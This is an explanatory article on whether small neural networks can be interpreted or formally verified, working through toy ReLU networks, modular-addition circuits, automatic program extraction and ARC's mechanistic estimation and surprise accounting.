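# Whether small neural networks can be interpreted or formally verified

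## What it means to interpret or verify a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. What it computes depends on stored numbers called parameters, most of which are weights that multiply other numbers. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the parameters by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people choose how a model learns but not what it learns.

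Mechanistic interpretability and formal verification are two research traditions that try to establish what a neural network does. Mechanistic interpretability works backwards from a network's parameters to the algorithm they carry out. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand, and repeats Chris Olah's comparison with reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. In formal verification, which grew out of the effort to prove software correct, researchers specify a property and try to prove that the network has it on every permitted input, including untested ones. Researchers in both fields often work on small networks, but they disagree about how much small size helps and whether the results apply to the large language models behind today's chatbots.

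### A network of thirteen numbers

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and returns zero for all others. Without the nonlinear function, extra layers would be pointless, because a chain of weighted sums can be rewritten as a single weighted sum.

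Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, writes out a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three neurons in the middle:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₂), c = ReLU(−x₂), output = a + b − c

The network has 13 parameters, several of them zero: six weights and three biases in the middle layer, and three weights and one bias in the output layer. For the inputs 3 and 2, neurons a, b and c give 1, 2 and 0, and the output is 3. The difference b − c always equals x₂, and a adds the amount, if any, by which x₁ exceeds x₂, so the output is the larger of the two inputs. This explanation is a complete interpretation of the network and very nearly a proof that it computes the maximum.

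Bollig then keeps the shape and changes the numbers:

a = ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂), b = ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂), c = ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂), output = 0.24a + 0.84b + 0.97c + 0.07

What this one computes is "less clear", as Bollig says. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. Those values suggest a slightly blurred version of the same maximum function. Trained networks tend to look like this second example, with no tidy ones and zeros, and the suggestion could be wrong in places that three tests do not reach. (It is.)

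### Three standards of success

We can investigate what the neurons do by interfering with them. Setting c to zero lowers the output for 3 and 2 from 3.05 to 2.05 but leaves the output for 4 and 9 unchanged, so c seems to supply the correction when x₁ is the larger number. Setting a to zero instead lowers the outputs to 2.72 and 8.28, which are less accurate but still recognisable as the maximums. A researcher might report that b and c form the circuit for taking a maximum. A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that supposedly produces some behaviour. In one large branch of this work, according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit counts as successful if it recovers the model's performance on a chosen set of queries. This standard is meaningful because interventions test causes and not just correlations. But it covers only the chosen queries, and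 an analysis can find one causal pathway while missing others that contribute to the same behaviour.

Under a more demanding standard, an explanation must account for all of the network's performance. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny test networks from the Alignment Research Center, defines such an explanation precisely as a mechanistic estimate of how well the network does, deduced from its structure and not from running it on samples. Bollig's second network is small enough to try this by hand. Suppose each input is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and an answer counts as right if it is within 0.1 of the larger number. When all the relevant neurons are on, the output is about 0.994x₁ − 0.002x₂ + 0.07 if x₁ is larger and 0.997x₂ − 0.005x₁ + 0.07 if x₂ is larger, and both are close enough. When x₂ is less than about 9% of x₁, neuron b switches off and the output is too high.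 For example, it is 10.85 for inputs of 10 and 0. The wrong answers fill a thin triangle covering 3.8% of the possible pairs, so we can deduce that the accuracy is 96.2% without drawing any samples.

Mechanistic estimates can be poor. If a network must choose among ten options, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy that can be made without looking at the weights. ARC therefore compares an estimate's error with the error of random sampling using the same amount of compute. It reserves "full understanding" for a stricter test, which measures how surprising the network's accuracy remains given the explanation, and how many surprising facts the explanation must assume.

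Proof is the remaining standard, and it begins with a specification. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as a condition on the input and a condition on the output. The network meets it if every input that satisfies the first condition produces an output that satisfies the second. For the network above, one specification is that whenever both inputs lie between 1 and 10, the output is within 0.07 of the larger input. In that range neurons a and b are always on (the sum inside b is at least −1 + 1.13 = 0.13), so only the two formulas already given apply. The error of a linear formula is greatest at a corner of its region, and checking the corners gives a worst case of about 0.062, at the inputs 1 and 1, which proves the specification for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. Extending the range down to 0 makes the specification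 false, with the inputs 10 and 0 as a counterexample.

Interpretation and verification treat the unexplained parts of a network differently. To test a circuit, researchers typically replace the parts they have not explained with something neutral, such as zero, and check whether the behaviour survives. In a proof, they must assume that any unexplained component takes the values that would hurt performance most. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) describe this as the most pessimistic replacement possible in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

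### What a proof can promise

For most tasks, people cannot write down the property they care about. Bollig remarks that if someone could define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, there would probably be no need for the network. Verifiers therefore prove narrower properties, of which the most studied is local robustness. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines a network as locally robust at a correctly classified input x₀ if every input within a small distance ε of x₀ receives the same class. For an image, this means that no change to the pixels within ε can alter the label. The guarantee covers only the area around that one image, so the next image needs a new proof.

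A global bound concerns the whole distribution of inputs. Gross and colleagues write it as

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

where M(t) is the model's output on input t, l is the correct answer, f scores the output against it, E is the average over all inputs, weighted by how likely they are, and b is the figure to prove. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula says that accuracy is at least b. A mechanistic estimate may miss in either direction, but a proved bound can only be too low. Global robustness, despite the similar name, is something else. It is a relation between several runs of the network, as *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) explains, and roughly it extends the demand for stability from one reference input to all of them. A network could satisfy it perfectly and still be wrong most of the time.

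A verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time. Bollig's network shows how a verifier can be sound without being complete. Suppose both inputs again lie between 1 and 10, and the verifier tracks only the range of each neuron. It finds that a lies between 0.53 and 5.3, b between 0.13 and 11.2, and c between 0 and 9.27, so the output must lie between 0.31 and 19.74. These bounds are correct but loose. Real outputs stay between 1.06 and 10.04, because the inputs that make c large make b small, and the verifier misses this connection by tracking each range separately. If the task is to prove that the output never exceeds 11, the verifier must return "unknown" even though the property holds. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) contrasts such verifiers with complete methods,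 which eventually produce either a proof or a genuine counterexample.

A verifier's soundness guarantee applies to the network as a mathematical function, but the program that runs on a chip may round numbers differently. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) reports constructions that exploit this difference to cause wrong results from every sound verifier the researchers knew of.

### Attention heads and the residual stream

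Most language models are transformers, which add some machinery to the layers described above. Gross and colleagues studied a very small transformer whose task is to identify the largest number in a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each number is a token, which in an ordinary language model would be a word or piece of a word.

The model first looks up a list of 32 numbers for each token and adds another 32 that encode the token's position. The resulting lists form the start of the residual stream, the running total that passes through the network from input to output. Each later component computes something from the stream and adds its result back in. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) likens the stream to a shared memory because components add to it and do not overwrite it. Since the final total is a sum, an interpreter can also separate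 it into the contributions of its parts.

An attention head moves information between positions. It separately computes how much weight to give the current position and each earlier one, and what to copy from the positions with high weight. In this model, the weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in the token's value. Given the tokens 5, 58, 12 and 60, the head puts roughly 92% of its weight on the 60 and nearly all the rest on the 58. It then copies information from those positions into the stream at the last position, where a final set of weights turns the total into 64 scores. The highest score determines the answer.

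This takes 8,320 parameters: 2,048 for the tokens, 128 for the positions, 4,096 for the head and 2,048 for the final scores. Full-sized transformers have many layers, each with many heads. Between the attention steps there are blocks of ordinary neurons like those in Bollig's examples, but far wider.

### Why size matters

The small transformer takes four tokens, each with 64 possible values, so it has 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. A computer can run the model on all of them, which proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the model works. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four because that was the longest length for which this brute-force check was feasible. A fifth token would raise the number of inputs above a billion.

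GPT-2, the language model OpenAI described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of 1,024 tokens. It therefore has 50,257^1,024 possible full-length inputs, or about 10^4,814. A machine checking a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them.

A network with few parameters can still have too many possible inputs to check one by one. Bollig's 13-parameter network accepts any real numbers, so checking every input would never finish. The proof above worked only because there were so few cases. Each ReLU is either on or off, and each pattern of on and off gives one linear formula. Three ReLUs allow at most 8 patterns, while 300 allow up to about 10^90. Many patterns never occur in practice, and a good verifier can rule out whole groups of them at once. But *Do Feature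 Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids an explosive growth in running time in the worst cases. Bollig shows that an algorithm can decide any property of a ReLU network expressible in linear arithmetic, although it may take far too long to run.

"Small" covers an enormous range in this literature.

| Network | Parameters | What it does |
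|---|---|---|
| A network from ARC that its researchers fully explained | 10 | finds the smaller of two numbers |
| The examples from Bollig | 13 | take two numbers, return one |
| A network from ARC that its researchers could not fully explain | 432 | finds the second-largest of ten numbers |
| The transformer from Gross and colleagues | 8,320 | finds the largest of four tokens |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | predicts text |
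| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | works as a general-purpose language model |

The last row, Kimi K3, is a Chinese system from July 2026. Its maker, Moonshot, called it the world's largest open-weight model, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) gives its context as a million tokens. GPT-2 small has about 15,000 times as many parameters as the four-token transformer, and Kimi K3 has more than 22,000 times as many as GPT-2 small. Networks with up to a couple of thousand parameters can reasonably be called tiny. GPT-2 small is small only by the standards of language models. Verification researchers often count neurons instead of parameters, and the two counts can differ widely because a neuron with a thousand inputs has a thousand weights.

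### Four positions

Many interpretability researchers hold that people can reverse-engineer small networks. Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group, applies this view in its puzzle series, *Mech Interp Puzzles*. In most months, the group releases a small network trained on a toy task and invites readers to recover its algorithm.

People who build and use verifiers believe that small networks can already be formally verified. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), a study of a space application, the verifier Marabou always returned a definite answer on ReLU networks with one layer of ten neurons.

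ARC holds that even tiny networks are not understood, at least if understanding a network means explaining all of its performance. The largest network its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

Some researchers in the field share the worries behind the view that success on small networks is little evidence about large ones. Barez and colleagues warn that mechanistic analyses can scale poorly and are often incomplete, although they regard these as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. Those who expect results to carry over often appeal to the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar circuits recur in different networks. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that the hypothesis, if true, may allow knowledge from toy models to be applied to state-of-the-art ones.

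## The case that small networks can be reverse-engineered completely

Optimists about reverse engineering point out that when researchers take apart small networks trained on simple tasks, they often find algorithms that a mathematician or programmer would recognise, although nobody put them there. Training could instead have produced weights that give right answers for no reason a person could follow.

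The standard example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network has about 227,000 parameters, more than enough to memorise the answers to all 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. But after training on only 30% of the questions, it could also answer the other 70%, so it must have found a general method.

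### Addition as rotation

The network represents each number a as a point on a circle at angle wa, using the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/P, where P is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 1, the numbers from 0 to P − 1 go round the circle once, and at frequency 2 they go round twice.

To add a and b, the network turns through both angles. It does this with two identities from school trigonometry:

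cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The wrapping takes care of itself, because a full turn leads back to the start. The network then gives every possible answer c a score, using a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is 1 if c is the right answer and lower if it is not.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7 at frequency 1, where each step is a seventh of a turn. The number 3 becomes the pair (−0.901, 0.434) and 5 becomes (−0.223, −0.975). The first two identities combine these into (0.62, 0.78), and the third gives the scores:

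| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The winner is 1, which is correct, since 8 is one more than 7. It beats its neighbours by 0.38.

Modulo 113, the points are much closer together. At frequency 1, the answers on either side of the right one score cos(2π/113) = 0.9985, only about 0.0015 below the right answer, so a slight error in the weights could reverse the order. Another frequency would not help, because it only changes which answers score this close. At frequency 14 they are the answers 8 places away, since 14 × 8 = 112, one step short of a full turn.

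Adding a second frequency helps. At frequency 35, the answers 8 places away score −0.990, so adding the scores from frequencies 14 and 35 rules them out. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds up five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next-highest answers, 16 places away, score about 2.59. The margin is therefore about 2.4, compared with 0.0015 for a single frequency.

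### The evidence that the network really does this

A network could give the same answers using a different algorithm, so the researchers looked for traces of this one in the weights. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies are strong in the lists of numbers that the network looks up for its inputs, and the later layers use 5 of those. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, account for all but under 0.55% of the total size of the weights that turn the activity of the 512 neurons into scores.

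The first two identities require multiplication, which is hard for ReLU neurons. An attention head can multiply because it scales the information it copies from a position by the weight it gives that position, and both can depend on the inputs. Two of the network's four heads multiply waves of a single frequency this way. The other two seem to only amplify the signal.

The researchers then altered the network to see how its loss changed, loss being the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything except the five frequencies cut it by 70%. When the researchers replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, the loss rose by 3% and the accuracy did not change.

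The 70% improvement is good evidence that the network produces its answers using the five waves. But the network does slightly worse than the formula, so the formula is not exactly what it computes. A weighted sum of the five waves accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores. The paper describes the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, which is reasonable as an account of how the network gets its answers, but less so if the explanation has to cover all of its behaviour.

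The training history provides further evidence. The network displays grokking, which means that it answers its training questions perfectly early on, fails on new ones for thousands of further passes through the data, and then improves on them abruptly. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure how well the network performed at each stage with only those waves, or without them. For the first 1,400 passes it only memorised. The waves grew between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while results on new questions hardly changed. Then weight decay, a constant pressure in training towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers, and results on new questions rose sharply. The explanation therefore allowed the researchers to detect a long build-up that they had not used to construct it and that the test results alone would not have revealed.

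Four more training runs with the same set-up produced the same algorithm, each with a different set of three or four frequencies. Networks for the moduli 53 and 109 also used it. However, the fit was worse in one run, trained on 80% of the questions, where the waves accounted for only 64% of the variation in the scores.

Researchers have also applied the approach to related tasks, including the group operations in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same waves and identities in an image-generating network that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

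Modular multiplication took longer to reverse-engineer. Networks learned it readily, but their weights seemed to contain every frequency at once, and researchers suspected a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the difficulty to the choice of Fourier transform. The usual transform suits addition, but one designed for multiplication again reveals a few clean frequencies. The network turns multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 3 equal to 3¹ and 5 equal to 3⁵. Adding the exponents gives 3⁶, which is 1 modulo 7, the same result as 3 × 5 = 15 = 14 + 1. The case is encouraging for optimists because the network had a readable algorithm all along, but it also shows that finding one can depend heavily on using the right mathematics.

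### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small networks do not always learn the same algorithm for the same task, so researchers cannot solve each task just once. They named the rotation method the clock, and trained networks to add modulo 59 with and without working attention. In the networks without it, every position always received the same weight, so the attention heads could not multiply, but these networks still learned to add perfectly.

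They did so by averaging. In the earlier example with seven numbers on a circle, the pairs 3 and 5, 2 and 6, and 0 and 1 all add up to 1 modulo 7, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is closest to. The regions around the lines look like pizza slices, which gives the method its name. The method needs absolute values instead of products, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

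The two algorithms score the answers differently. The clock's score is cos(w(a + b − c)), as before. The pizza's is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

With the clock, the right answer scores 1 for every pair. With the pizza, it scores 0.62 for 3 + 5 but only 0.22 for 2 + 6, because 2 and 6 are almost opposite each other and their midpoint falls near the centre, where all the slices meet. Real networks compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, while with three circles it was 91.4%.

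Researchers can also use the extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the network without attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula explained 75%. They then trained separate networks with attention strengths ranging from none to full, and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as attention increased. Wider networks switched at higher attention strengths.

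According to the paper's appendix, only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments arranged the numbers in circles. For transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The others used lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later study. Many of these networks had weakened attention, so the figures may not hold for ordinary transformers. Even so, only a minority of the networks used either of the two well-understood algorithms, though the task was one of the simplest in the field.

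One response is that the differences are superficial. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks share a more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem in which each frequency narrows the answer to some candidates and only the right answer fits every frequency. Whether two networks "do the same thing" then depends on how much detail the description includes. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to measure whether networks do the same thing without identifying the algorithm. They hand-coded six ways for a transformer to check that a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Their measure, which runs from 0 to 1, compares the networks'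 internal activity. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it detected the broad family as well as the individual method.

### Extracting programs automatically

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to automate such analysis completely. Their system, MIPS, takes a trained network and returns a Python program.

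MIPS works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory called the hidden state. It first searches for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so MIPS next converts the weights to a simpler equivalent set and rounds those very close to whole numbers. Then it analyzes the hidden states. In a network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit, 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters. The four clusters represent two bits, the current output digit and the digit to carry.

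At that point the network is a finite state machine, a device with a fixed number of states and a table of rules for moving between them. MIPS searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table. For binary addition, where x and y are the next two digits, it found:

output = 1 if an odd number of carry, x and y are 1, otherwise 0

new carry = 1 if carry + x + y is more than 1, otherwise 0

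This is the ripple-carry adder, the binary version of the column addition taught in school. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length. Their proof does not cover the network from which the program was extracted.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, counting a task as solved only if the program was 100% accurate. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when given examples of inputs and outputs, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. The total slightly overstates MIPS's ability, because 13 of its 32 successes consist of copying a recent item or adding up the last few. MIPS also failed on close variants of tasks it solved. It recovered addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes of failure.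 Sometimes noise blurred the clusters, so a few entries in the table were wrong and no simple formula fitted. In other cases, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network stored information as continuous quantities, so there were no clusters to find.

Transformers are harder, since each layer can combine the results of all earlier ones. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first rewrite the whole network in RASP, a programming language whose basic operations match those of a transformer's parts, such as selecting positions and averaging over them. The rewriting is exact if layer normalisation (a step that rescales the activations) is exactly linear, and approximate if it is only close to linear. The resulting program is no easier to read than the weights. For a four-layer transformer that finds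 the most frequent character in a string, it has 16,201,616 lines. The method then deletes every line that makes little difference to the output and replaces the learned tables of numbers with simple operations where it can. In this example, that leaves three lines, which compute how often each character occurs, use the frequencies as scores and choose the character with the highest score.

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of up to 50 characters and tested them on strings of up to 150. The method recovered a program for all eight algorithmic tasks where a network handled the longer strings. It also did so for 9 of 14 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as strings of correctly nested brackets. It recovered no program for the three tasks and three languages where networks failed on longer strings. A recovered program counts as a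 success if its predictions match the network's throughout at least 90% of the test strings. This is demanding because one wrong character spoils a string, but the program and the network can still disagree on up to one string in ten.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) make the problem easier by changing the network. Their transformer keeps intermediate results as separate numbers instead of mixing them in a shared stream, and training gradually forces each part to choose definite inputs. The extracted Python programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks. For the task of finding the larger of two consecutive numbers, the simplified program is y + ReLU(x − y), the same function that Bollig's first network computes with hand-picked weights. On a task simulating motion in a magnetic field, accuracy was 2%.

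### What the successes have in common

In most of these cases the interpreters already knew the algorithm, or at least its ingredients. A puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street shows how much this helps. The firm published a hand-built network with thousands of layers and whole-number weights, and asked readers to find out what it did. A student named Alex simplified it from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 and gave it to automatic solvers, which ran without finishing. He got further by asking what a puzzle-maker would probably hide. The layer widths repeated 32 times, which suggested a hash function, a scrambling procedure that is easy to run and hard to reverse. He tried the common ones and MD5 matched. He could then pair neurons with the variables of MD5, and he found a bug that the designers had not noticed. The pizza algorithm is a partial exception, since nobody had described it before,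 but Zhong and colleagues found it by noticing where a known algorithm didn't fit.

The tasks also have exact answers and a structure that a short formula can capture. Their inputs come from a finite set, which is sometimes small enough to check completely. Nanda and colleagues could test their claims about modular addition on all 12,769 inputs, and the four-token transformer from Gross and colleagues can also be checked on every input. Huang and colleagues had to rely on a sample because their inputs were strings of up to 150 characters, and there are far too many of those to test.

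Sceptics can object that researchers chose these tasks because the resulting networks would be easy to reverse-engineer, and the papers provide some support for this. Michaud and colleagues discarded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, and they favoured operations such as maximum and absolute value because ReLU networks should handle those easily. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula-finding software could not express. A success rate on such a collection is weak evidence of how often an arbitrary small network could be reverse-engineered.

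Huang and colleagues have the best answer to this. They predicted that the networks containing a short program would be those that still work on inputs longer than any in training. Anyone can measure that without looking inside the network, so the prediction could have failed. It held for every algorithmic task they tried. On the formal languages, however, 5 of the 14 networks that worked on longer inputs did not yield a program.

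## The case that even tiny networks are not understood

Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network of about 227,000 parameters adds numbers. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have put substantial effort into a network of 432 parameters and report that they do not fully understand it. Both can be true because ARC has a stricter standard for what counts as an explanation.

The 432-parameter network belongs to AlgZoo, a collection of transformers and recurrent networks that ARC released in January 2026. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and were trained on four kinds of simple algorithmic task. ARC released them partly to argue that researchers who hope to understand networks completely have spent too much effort on partial accounts of enormous models and too little on complete accounts of slightly complicated ones. Language models can easily do the AlgZoo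 tasks, so fully understanding a language model would require understanding computations like these.

### Deduction instead of sampling

Running a network on random inputs and counting the right answers is a good way to estimate its accuracy, but it relies on the assumption that untested inputs resemble the tested ones, and it doesn't explain the result. A mechanistic estimate may not use that assumption.

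ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with a network whose structure, as analysed so far, suggests an average output of 0. Someone tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator counts those 100 outputs as 1 and keeps its estimate of 0 for all the other inputs, so with a million possible inputs it returns 0.0001. To return 1, it also needs an explanation of why the output is always 1. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". One ARC researcher, writing in a personal capacity, describes the working rule as never assuming that the unseen behaviour of a network, or of any part of it, resembles the behaviour already seen.

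ARC conjectures that deduction can always do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. For every network architecture there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the parameters a short explanation to feed it, such that for any tolerance ε:

running time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time for one run of the network

squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the network's output

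The right-hand sides are the running time and the expected squared error of averaging 1/ε² random runs. If ε is 0.01, the estimator may take roughly as long as 10,000 runs and must be as accurate as their average. "Short" means the explanation's length is at most proportional to the number of parameters.

In this version, the explanation could just state the answer. To prevent this, ARC gives the network an additional input, the context, and requires one explanation to produce good estimates on average over random contexts, so memorising a single number does not help.

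The principle rests on an intuition about coincidences. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a logic circuit outputs 1 on half of its inputs, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. ARC argues that if the gap is too large to be chance, some structure must be causing it, and an explanation can identify that structure. But the gap could also be chance. For example, perhaps only 10 of the input bits matter, and the circuit just happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then there is nothing deeper to explain, but the estimator can check the combinations directly, or as many as it has time for.

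*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) makes the bolder conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it has access to the process that selected the parameters. If so, it should be possible to estimate, without playing any games, how often one chess-playing network beats another. So far ARC has beaten sampling on wide networks with random weights, but its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* leaves trained networks as an open problem.

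### Measuring surprise in bits

The stricter test that ARC reserves for full understanding is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduces with a small logic circuit. The circuit takes eight true-or-false inputs. Its gates look random, but it outputs TRUE every time. The question is how surprising this remains once someone has explained it:

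total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss. With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. A very simple explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. This takes 1 bit to specify, because the gate could have been an AND, and leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106 bits, of surprise. The new total is 107 bits.

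A much better explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, so the last gate computes "A or not A". Confirming this takes 23 yes-or-no checks on the gates, each of which could have gone the other way. The output is then no surprise, so the total is 23 bits.

ARC judges whether an explanation's total surprise is low enough by comparing it with the amount of optimisation that went into selecting the network, also measured in bits. If training had to reach a target that random weights would hit once in 2⁴⁰ tries, a full explanation should contain about 40 bits of surprise. An explanation with 100 bits would list coincidences that probably have a common cause.

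### Ten parameters, explained

ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, and they update their memory h with each new number x₀, x₁, … as follows:

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W hₜ + U xₜ)

scores = V hₙ

Here n is the length of the sequence, and U, W and V are tables of weights. The highest score determines the network's answer. A network with d neurons has d weights in U, d² in W and nd in V. That gives 10 parameters for two neurons and two numbers, 32 for four neurons and three numbers, and 432 for sixteen neurons and ten numbers. The inputs are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

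In the smallest case, the second-largest number is just the smaller of the two. Rescaling the neurons, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged, turns the two input weights into +1 and −1. Call the neurons A and B. The four weights in W are then −p, q, r and −s, where p and s are at most 1 and q and r are at least 1. After both numbers, the neurons hold:

if x₀ is positive: A = ReLU(x₁ − p x₀), B = ReLU(r x₀ − x₁)

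if x₀ is negative: A = ReLU(x₁ − q x₀), B = ReLU(s x₀ − x₁)

The network's choice depends on the score for the second position minus the score for the first. This difference is βB − αA, with α and β positive, and it should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is. Depending on which neurons are on, it takes the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ with different coefficients in six regions:

| Sign of x₀ | Neurons on | a₀ | a₁ |
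|---|---|---|---|
| positive | A only | αp | α |
| positive | both | αp + βr | α + β |
| positive | B only | βr | β |
| negative | A only | αq | α |
| negative | both | αq + βs | α + β |
| negative | B only | βs | β |

The ranges of p, q, r and s guarantee that A is on alone only when x₁ is larger, and B only when x₀ is larger. The network is therefore always right in those four regions. It can make mistakes only where both neurons are on, which is where x₀ and x₁ can be equal. In that case, the answer switches at a₀x₀ = a₁x₁, which is correct only if a₀ and a₁ are equal. ARC found that they agree to about 1 part in 2,048.

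The error rate follows from this by geometry. On a plot of x₀ against x₁, the network's dividing line is off by about 1/4,096 radian in each of the two regions, and the inputs are spread evenly in all directions around the origin. The share of wrong answers is therefore 2/4,096 divided by 2π, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured. This estimate takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

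ARC's surprise tally for this explanation is:

| What the explanation checks | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions with one neuron on | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in the two regions with both on | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The four comparisons in the second row follow from the sizes in the first, so the total could arguably be 36, but the difference does not affect the argument. ARC judges, without having measured it, that 40 bits is a plausible match for the optimisation in training, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. The explanation also shows how to build a version by hand that makes no mistakes. In that version, p, q, r and s are all 1, the output weights are +1 and −1, and the neurons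 compute ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁).

### Thirty-two parameters and approximate symmetry

This analysis is essentially brute force, since it checks every region. A recurrent network applies its ReLUs again at each step, so the number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. The checks would soon take more compute than sampling, and their surprise would exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights, which is the upper limit on how much optimisation training could have done.

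ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks for the 32-parameter network, which is right 98.5% of the time. In the perfect two-neuron network, for example, changing the sign of both inputs swaps the values of neurons A and B, so checking the regions where x₀ is positive also covers those where it is negative. In a trained network, such a symmetry is only approximate. Treating it as exact reduces both the work and the surprise but introduces some error.

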